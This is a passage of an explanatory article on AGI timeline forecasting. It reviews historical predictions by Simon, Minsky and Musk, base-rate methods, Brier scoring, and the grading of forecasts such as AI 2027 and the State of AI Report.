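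In the AI Futures Project's model, once AI can automate AI research, it speeds up the development of systems that can do everything else, so it doesn't first have to improve at law or accounting in step with software. This avoids the problem of the slowest occupation, but it requires AI to be good at the parts of research that are hard to score, such as choosing which experiment to run.

The evidence on that is mixed. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this kind of judgment, which researchers call research taste, on tasks with verifiable answers. METR's November tests included judgments that a program can't easily check, and the models fell short on them. They produced no evaluation that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There is good reason to take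 a date of 2027 seriously if the first result carries over to open-ended research, but if METR's result is more typical of research, the software trend should continue for some time without producing AGI.

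## The record of predictions that AGI was near, and what it shows

Forecasters can't test their methods against a past arrival of AGI, but they can check how earlier predictions turned out. Researchers have predicted human-level machines since the 1950s, and the early deadlines all passed without one. Sceptics often conclude that today's predictions are wrong too. Whether that follows depends on what the early forecasters said, how typical they were, and some simple probability.

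### What the forecasters said

| Forecaster | Wording | Deadline | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | In twenty years, machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Failed |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 | Failed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation," the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved" | About 1997 | Failed |
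| Minsky, as quoted in 1970 | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1978 | Failed, but he denied saying it |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | 2023 | Failed |
| Ray Kurzweil, since 1999 | "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" | 2029 | Open |
| Elon Musk, 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | 2025 | Failed |
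| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI probably "smarter than any single human" the next year | 2025 | Failed |

Simon made dated predictions in a conference banquet speech in Pittsburgh in November 1957. In the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that computers would do four things within ten years. In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Sullivan (1997) compared the list with what had happened by then.

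| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997 |
| A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | In 1996 a program proved a conjecture from the 1930s, but a person had proposed it |
| A computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value | Sullivan couldn't name a clear case |
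| Most theories in psychology would be computer programs or statements about programs | Computer models became influential, but most theories didn't take that form |

The chess and mathematics results came about 30 years late. Neither required AGI, which Simon mentioned in the speech only as part of the "visible future", without giving a date. He also admitted that very few successful programs of the kind he had in mind existed yet, according to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). One could tell the letter A from a round figure, and several others could play rudimentary chess.

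Simon never disowned his list of predictions. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called it "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make the same predictions again. He was presumably judging whether the predicted events had happened and ignoring whether they had happened on time.

Simon's sentence about "any work that a man can do" is usually dated to 1965, as in RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020). Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, traced it to a 1960 text, which makes the deadline 1980. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep many jobs because of comparative advantage. Even if machines can do everything, it makes economic sense to use them where their lead over people is greatest and leave the rest to people. Muehlhauser thinks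 this makes it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI. But comparative advantage affects which jobs are worth giving to machines, not which jobs they can do, so Simon's claim about capability still covered any work a person can do.

The Minsky quotation from 1970 is much less reliable. It comes from Darrach (1970), a *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later said the quotation was made up. One of Shakey's developers complained that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser also found plain errors. Darrach calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and writes that Shakey could explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. A more reliable example of Minsky's optimism is in his 1967 book, where he wrote that "few compartments of intellect will remain outside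 the machine's realm."

### People who disagreed at the time

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field of AI. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1961 he had suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple job, which is a fair description of a neural network.

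He suggested this at a panel discussion where Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed case against the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that people rely on context and on a sense of what matters, which they can't spell out as rules for a programmer. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak, but decided that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Some of Dreyfus's remarks dated quickly. He wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, which was true in 1965, but a program beat him in 1967.

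Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) also call Dreyfus prescient in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They point out that by any reasonable measure, the Dartmouth scientists should have been the more reliable forecasters. The scientists were leading experts writing about their own field, while Dreyfus was an outsider with a hostile tone, so someone in 1965 who relied on credentials would have believed the wrong side.

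In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that it had not produced the major results its supporters had promised. Methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. The British government then stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities.

Dreyfus, Shannon and Lighthill were not a small minority among experts. A 1972 survey that Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the next year asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a 2013 blog post, gives the 63 answers:

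| Years until adult human-level machines | Answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) compared this with later surveys, and almost all of them predicted a shorter wait. The answer options were far apart, so someone who expected 35 years may have picked 50. Even so, only 17 of the 63 respondents chose 20 years or less. The 26 who chose more than 50 years were right, if the systems of 2022 don't count as AGI.

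### From expert systems to Elon Musk

Muehlhauser puts the peak of early optimism between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow task, such as configuring orders for computers. Even during that boom, senior AI researchers on a 1984 panel warned their colleagues that inflated expectations could end in disaster. The phrase "AI winter" comes from that panel.

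Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, revived the practice of predicting a date in 1993. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and the later date has not yet passed.

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has predicted 2029 for more than 25 years, and for much of that time it was an unusual date. Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), describes a book whose 18 respondents expected AGI in 2099 on average, while Kurzweil still said 2029 and Brooks himself said 2200. Whether Kurzweil is right could depend on which version of the Turing test is used, since GPT-4.5 has passed only a short one. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to grade his earlier predictions about technology. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own grading of them was very inaccurate.

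Musk, who runs xAI, has given much shorter timelines. In a July 2020 interview with the *New York Times*, he estimated that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and a month later he said it could take up to two years. He gave no test for "smarter". By the end of 2025 the best models beat most people at competition mathematics, but few people would call them smarter than any human. METR measured an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

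Musk's predictions about self-driving cars have a similar record. Brooks recounts that Musk predicted in 2015 that Teslas would have complete autonomy by 2017, in 2017 that people would be able to sleep in them in about two years, and in 2019 that a million of them would need no human attention the following year. None of this happened on time. A reader can reasonably give a new date from Musk less weight than one from someone with a better record, but his record is weak evidence about forecasters who use other methods.

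### Collecting the predictions

Famous quotations don't show how common such predictions were. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 statements about the future of AI that two researchers had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. This involved some guesswork, because "within thirty years" could mean 30 years or 15.

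The most common forecast was that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Among experts, 21 of 62 predictions (34%) fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 (39%) among journalists, writers and other non-experts. The two groups' predictions had almost the same distribution, and so did the 15 predictions that had already failed. Experts' dates often differed by 50 years.

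Armstrong and Sotala think experts predict AGI badly because they get no feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts that AGI will arrive in 20 years may never learn to do better.

They also tested the popular claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster was likely to die. Only 12 of those predictions gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they found no support for the claim.

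The similarity between experts and non-experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Journalists often get their dates from experts, so the two groups might agree even if the experts had good reasons for their dates. The 15 failed predictions are too few for a precise comparison, and the ones made by experts are also counted in the expert group. Most importantly, the other 80 predictions had not reached their deadlines by 2012. The median date in the database was 2030, so it is too early to say that the typical prediction was wrong.

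AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a later analysis of the same collection. After removing duplicates, survey results and statements that weren't about general AI, AI Impacts had 65 predictions. Age had practically no correlation with the predicted wait (r = −0.017), which is further evidence against the claim about lifetimes. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waits, but the six from before 1980 were all shorter than the median wait of 30 years. If early predictions were no different from later ones, that would happen with a probability of about 1.6%:

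0.5⁶ = 0.016

AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, although the groups were small and hard to match. We would expect this gap if people with exciting opinions are more likely to publish them. A collection of public predictions can also miss very pessimistic people. According to *AI timeline predictions*, a 2012 post about the original database, nobody before the 1990s gave a date more than 50 years ahead. Many early sceptics said that AI was impossible, so they gave no date to record.

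The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who mostly knew each other from 1990s mailing lists, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. A different search might have found a different pattern. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, 82% of those polled at a 2006 conference for the field's 50th anniversary expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years or never to arrive. So the joke that experts always say "twenty years" is untrue of experts as a whole, though it fits many who published a date.

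### "They were always wrong, so they are wrong now"

As long as AGI doesn't exist, every prediction of AGI whose deadline has passed will have failed, whether AGI is one year away or 500. In 1902, every prediction of powered aeroplane flight whose deadline had passed had also failed, and the Wright brothers flew the next year. The 100% failure rate is therefore no evidence about how close AGI is, although the length of time that has passed without AGI is some evidence.

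Bayes' rule gives the effect of hearing another prediction:

new odds = old odds × (chance of such predictions if AGI is near ÷ chance if it is not)

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, and prominent people announce that AGI is near in 90% of the decades when it is and 90% of the decades when it isn't. An announcement is then equally likely whether or not AGI is near, so it isn't evidence either way, and the chance stays at 20%.

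The historical record is a good reason to think that predictions that AGI is near are common when it is far away, which supports ignoring a new one. It doesn't support lowering the 20%. That would make sense only if such predictions were rarer when AGI is near than when it is not, and it is hard to see why they would be.

In practice, the two frequencies are probably not quite equal. Muehlhauser reports that the database contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, so researchers don't make them at a constant rate. If people predict AGI more often when the field is making progress, a wave of predictions is weak evidence that AGI is near. For example, if waves occur 90% of the time when AGI is near and 60% of the time when it isn't, seeing one would raise the chance that AGI is near from 20% to 27%. A forecaster who can see the progress directly should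 use that and not count the predictions as additional evidence.

### A date that keeps receding

Critics also object that the date of AGI always moves away as it approaches. As with the Metaculus medians, this can happen without any loss of confidence in AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, as long as it hasn't arrived already. The median wait is the number of years n after which the chance of still having no AGI is 50%:

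0.95ⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.95 = 13.5 years

The median is always 13.5 years ahead. It would have been mid-2003 at the start of 1990 and mid-2023 at the start of 2010.

However, this defence gets weaker with time. If the chance of AGI were 5% a year, there would be a 36% chance of seeing none for 20 years, but less than a 3% chance of seeing none for 70 years (0.95⁷⁰). A forecaster who had given the same 5% since 1956 should by now suspect that it was too high. Someone who had always put the median 20 years ahead would be in a slightly better position, because that forecast implies about a 9% chance of waiting 70 years.

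In 1959 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Turing, guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected machines to design better machines and transform science by 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away. The milestones differ a little, but the wait did not get shorter over those 11 years. That period is too short to prove that he was reasoning badly, although all of his dates turned out to be much too early.

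Other dates have stayed fixed. In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg of DeepMind gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and in September 2026 he gave the same year for his "minimal" AGI. Kurzweil has also kept his date of 2029. Their predictions are easier to prove wrong than one that moves every year, and both deadlines are close.

### What 70 years without AGI implies

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of an event from past attempts when one starts with no idea how likely it is. After n attempts without a success, the chance of success on the next one is 1 ÷ (n + 2). Counting each year since 1956 as an attempt gives n = 70, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. The chance of ten more years without it is:

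71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

That leaves a 12% chance of AGI within ten years (1 − 71/81). By the same rule, the median date is 71 years away, in 2097.

By this calculation, seventy years of failure don't bring the chance of AGI close to zero, nor do they support a confident prediction that it will arrive in the next few years. But the rule has a serious flaw. It gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, before any attempts have been made. Someone using it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91%, a bolder forecast than Simon's.

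Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this in a 2021 report. He compared AGI with other ambitious research goals and major technologies to choose a more sensible starting chance. He settled on about 1 in 300 for the first year, with a plausible range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A starting chance of 1 in 300 makes the chance for the next year 1 ÷ (n + 300).

| Chance for the first year | Chance in 1956 of AGI within ten years | Chance in 2026 of AGI within ten years |
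|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 3% |

The lower starting chances also make the 70 failures less informative, because someone who expected AGI to be hard is not surprised that it has taken a long time.

Davidson counted attempts by the amount of research and computing power as well as by years, because a year of research in 1960 involved a few dozen people and a year in 2026 involves a huge industry. If research grows by 10% a year, the next ten years will contain about 1.6 times as much of it as all the previous years combined, which makes an early date more likely. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%.

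These figures leave out what current AI systems can do, so they are only a starting point for a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks the AI results of 2026 are five times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as they are if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by five raises Laplace's 12% to 41% and the 3% in the last row to 12%. Two people can agree about how impressive GPT-6 Astra is and still give very different chances because they started from different base rates. The factor of five is invented, and a forecaster who gives 90% needs a much larger factor and should be able to defend it.

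### What has changed since the 1960s

The clearest difference between the early predictions and current ones is the computing power available. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. The 704 did about 12,000 calculations per second. Ajeya Cotra's estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ per second, about 80 billion times as many. If the early predictions failed mainly for lack of computing power, their failure has little bearing on predictions made now.

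But early researchers also lacked a method. Shannon pointed out that even if a machine had as many components as the brain, nobody would know how to connect them. Developers now use training programs to adjust the connections, which avoids much of this problem and Dreyfus's objection that nobody could write down the rules. Critics who were right about hand-written rules are therefore not necessarily right about systems that learn from examples.

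Ordinary researchers' opinions have changed as well. In 1972 their median answer was 50 years. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey it was 18 years for high-level machine intelligence, a more demanding event. Simon and Minsky were more optimistic than most of their colleagues, but someone who predicts AGI within 20 years today is close to the median, which can still be wrong, as it was in 1972.

Some of the best-known people who now predict AGI soon used to expect it much later. In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Eli Lifland, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, takes this to mean a median of perhaps 2070. Kokotajlo's dates moved decades earlier as systems improved, so a habit of always saying "soon" can't explain them.

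Forecasters also get more feedback than they used to, at least on smaller questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is a reason to trust similar forecasts about a year ahead, but a much weaker reason to trust inferences from benchmark scores to AGI, because nobody has had any feedback on those.

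Many early AI researchers believed that a program that played great chess would contain the essence of intelligence. Deep Blue eventually beat the world champion but could do nothing else. A 1982 article in *Fortune* called this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy". Extrapolating from software tasks to AGI carries a similar risk, though the comparison is inexact because language models are far broader than any chess program.

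## Scoring a forecast before its date arrives

Nobody can yet say whether "AGI by 2040" is right, but the forecaster has usually made other predictions with nearer dates, some of which have passed. A reader can score the predictions whose dates have passed, compare a detailed scenario with events so far, or look at how a forecaster's probabilities have changed. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, so the few that exist are worth examining closely.

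### The Brier score

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible forecaster scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters and three invented questions about what an AI system will do by the end of a year.

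| Question | Outcome | A's forecast | A's penalty | B's forecast | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 80% on a coding test? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Win gold in a physics contest? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Run a shop at a profit for a month? | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| **Average** | | | **0.28** | | **0.20** |

A and B both expected all three events, and both were wrong about the shop. B has the better score because B was less sure. A did slightly worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time.

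Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so:

(0.7 × 0.3²) + (0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.21

Saying 100% would raise the expected penalty to 0.30, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25.

Three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster. If 90% was the correct probability for each of A's questions, and the questions were independent, there was still a 27% chance that at least one event would not happen (1 − 0.9³). Someone who gave the correct probabilities would therefore score 0.28 or worse about a quarter of the time.

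### Why near questions are only partial evidence

Forecasting a benchmark score one year ahead mostly means extending a trend. Forecasting AGI also requires judging which abilities are still missing and how hard they are to build, so someone who forecasts benchmark scores well can still be bad at forecasting AGI.

Near questions also can't separate two views of AGI unless the people who hold them expect different answers. Suppose someone who expects AGI by 2030 gives a benchmark result a 70% chance, and someone who expects AGI after 2060 gives it 60%. If the result is achieved, the odds in favour of the first person rise by a factor of only 1.17 (70 ÷ 60). A reader who thought the two equally likely to be right would now favour the first by 54% to 46%.

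Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 from a survey of 421 people. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

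Four of them were about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
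| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier penalty of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, both close to the maximum of 1. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four surprises, so the mistakes are not independent. Someone who underestimated those improvements would have missed every question in the table.

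Despite the AI experts' advantage, superforecasters and experts in the relevant subject had nearly identical accuracy across the 38 questions. On green technology, both groups overestimated progress, the experts by more. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Forecasters who generally expected fast technological progress would have done better on the AI questions but worse on the green technology ones.

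The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A person can score well on such questions by expecting little to happen, and a good score earned that way is poor evidence that their AGI forecasts are accurate.

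The institute had hoped to learn whose views about the distant future to trust. It found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. It is similarly difficult to decide whose AGI dates to trust.

One question that resolves in 2030 is directly about AGI. The question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he hasn't, the penalties will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, which gives the superforecasters little credit over the experts because both groups thought it unlikely. If he has, the penalties will be 0.98 and 0.83.

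### Have forecasters caught up?

The institute's later panel, which also supplied the 2050 date for AGI, forecast that AI's best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, would be 14%. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

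That score comes from the problems for the third quarter of 2025. The test's organisers keep changing the problems, and a model could do worse on another set. The question will still resolve at 33% or higher, so the panel's forecast was too low. But the size of the error depends partly on which set of problems produced the best score. A panelist who had a typical set in mind may have misjudged the models by less than 19 points.

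The institute concludes that experts have been underestimating benchmark progress, and it cites the 2022 tournament as earlier evidence. Its panelists also disagreed. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the same hard problems by 2030, so some forecasters may turn out to be right even if the median is wrong.

The participants in the survey that Epoch AI analysed did not show the same bias. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and half of all participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

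| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
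| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

They were too low on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and nearly exact on the other two. Their largest errors were on outcomes other than benchmark scores, some too high and some too low.

This group may have done better because its members followed AI closely and expected fast progress. But they also had an easier task, since they were forecasting only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants had forecast almost three years ahead. The two studies therefore can't show how much of the underestimation came from who was forecasting and how much from how far ahead they were looking.

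### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* can't have a Brier score because it describes a single course of events without attaching probabilities to it. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead compared the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. A pace of 100% means that a quantity changed as fast as it did in the scenario, and 50% means half as fast.

In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario came out in April 2025, so in the nine months to the end of the year, the world had made about six months of the scenario's progress. That put it where the scenario had expected it to be around the end of September.

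The pace also gives a new date for the events still to come. In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. The start of that year is 21 months after publication:

21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, or December 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo also give late 2027, but then move the date to mid-2028 because they expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly than before.

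They revised the pace to about 75% in July 2026. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. The same calculation converts that range to dates between March and October 2027. In response to the result, Kokotajlo moved his own date for the automated coder one month earlier.

The individual results behind the average vary widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, but in the scenario leading companies were worth that much in June. Progress in METR's 80% time horizon was at 104% of the pace of a central curve from the project's original model, but only 66% of the pace of the curve on the graph that the authors first shared, which contained an error. The forecast's score on this measure therefore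 depends on which curve is treated as the prediction.

The choice of average matters as much. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want those to dominate, so they averaged the categories. They also reported that averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and that the median prediction was 84%.

The worst benchmark result depends heavily on the grader's choices. The scenario predicted that AI agents would go from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by "mid-2025", a rise of 13 points. Lifland and Kokotajlo used a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, which is 19% of the predicted rise. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a more favourable outside review, used 80% for the same model, which is 62% of the rise. It also counted the 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached at the end of September, which is 77% of the rise. Lifland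 had intended "mid-2025" to end in August, but he admitted in a comment on wingspan's *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) that he had never made this clear.

Progress can also look slow because the starting estimate was too high. The authors now think that AI was speeding up programmers less in early 2025 than they believed when they wrote the scenario. To use invented figures, suppose they estimated a speed-up of 1.3 times and predicted it would reach 1.6, then learned that it had gone from 1.1 to 1.3. The speed-up grew during the year, but measured from the original estimate, there was no progress. The low grade reflects a mistake about the starting point rather than the rate of change.

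For the August grading, the AI Futures Project dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one about SWE-bench. Focusing on recent predictions is defensible, but removing a very low result raises the average even if nothing else changes, so some of the rise from 65% may come from the new selection rather than from faster progress in 2026.

The August grading also found misses that can't be expressed as a pace. The scenario had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the authors saw no sign of this. They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the security level that the scenario gave its leading company.

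The weakness of this grading is that the same people wrote the predictions, interpreted the vague ones, estimated quantities that nobody publishes, chose the average, and then used the result in their next forecast. An independent grader with the same spreadsheet could have arrived at 60% or 85% without making an error. None of this suggests that they graded themselves generously, and on SWE-bench they were harsher than the outside reviewer. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The AI Futures Project meets that standard, but independent grading of its forecasts would require a separate organisation.

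### The State of AI Report's hits and misses

The *State of AI Report* has graded its own predictions every year since 2019. Its publishers don't edit the predictions afterwards, and they give a reason for each verdict. State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded predictions: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

The half points have become more important. Only eight of the first 59 predictions were partial hits, but five of the ten from 2025 were. The 2025 predictions score 45% with half credit and 20% without it. One of the five partial hits was that opposition to data centres would spread across the United States and affect the 2026 elections. The opposition became a campaign issue, so the publishers called the prediction partly right. A stricter grader would have waited for the November results and called it a miss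 if they showed no effect.

A hit rate of 48% is hard to interpret without knowing how likely the events were. The publishers point out that most of their predictions are about unusual events, so a coin toss isn't a fair comparison. They could settle this by attaching a probability to each prediction. If readers treat each prediction as certain and count partial hits as failures, the Brier score is 0.52, far worse than always saying 50%. If the publishers had given every prediction a 48% chance, they would have scored 0.25 for the same list. Neither score measures their judgment, because they never said how sure they were.

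The publishers' misses have more to do with timing than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion to train a single model within a year. They graded that a miss, though spending passed that amount later. "AGI 2027" is a prediction about timing, so their record in other respects is a poor guide to it.

Outside graders are rarer. *2025 in AI predictions* checked a collection of forecasts that expired at the end of 2025. Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. None did, so his penalty is 0.36. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year, defined as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. The reviewer marked that forecast false too. Both forecasts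 were precise enough for an outsider to grade.

### The revision test

Forecasters can also fail a test before any event resolves. They fail if they expect to give a higher probability next year to an event happening by a fixed date, such as AGI by the end of 2030, but don't raise their probability now.

Suppose a forecaster says 40% today and thinks there is a 40% chance of good results this year, which would raise the figure to 55%. Bad results would then have to lower it to 30%:

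(0.4 × 55%) + (0.6 × 30%) = 40%

A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might give later, weighted by how likely each is. A forecaster whose probability rises from 20% to 30% to 40% to 50%, always for the same kind of reason, has probably been reacting too slowly.

A forecast should change as time passes, even without news. If someone gives AGI a 10% chance this year and a 50% chance by the end of 2030, and the year passes without AGI or any other news, the chance by 2030 falls to 44% (40 ÷ 90) and the median date moves past 2030. This drop is consistent with the original forecast because there was also a 10% chance that AGI would arrive and the figure would rise to 100%, and the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is still 50%. A fall to 30% in a year with no news would be inconsistent with the original forecast.

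Forecasters can also change their minds too much. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all the changes until the question resolves should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for a start at 50%. Going from 50% to 80%, back to 50% and to 80% again gives a total of 0.27 before the answer is known. One such case could be bad luck, but a forecaster who does this on many questions is overreacting to the news.

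The test is hard to apply to published AGI forecasts because most of them are median dates. Members of the AI Futures Project moved theirs later during 2025 and earlier in April, August and November 2026. In April, the project reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. Three revisions that were each equally likely to go either way would all go the same way 25% of the time, so the 2026 revisions are little evidence of bias. Brendan Halstead's forecast in the project's August update is easier to test because he gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and readers can follow that number from one update to the next.

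Sarma and colleagues found that over about five years, expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved towards earlier dates. Together with the low benchmark forecasts from 2022, these shifts suggest that many forecasters updated too slowly. But the shifts are not independent evidence, since everyone was watching the same AI systems improve, and a few years of truly surprising progress would have had the same effect.

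A revision can also leave a forecaster less certain. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project wrote that another year of data should, on average, narrow its range of dates. But the range could widen if progress looks slow, because the remaining probability would spread over more distant years.

### Benchmarks too slow, AGI dates too early

The superforecasters of 2022 underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, while Elon Musk and others predicted AGI too early. Different people made these errors, but one person could make both.

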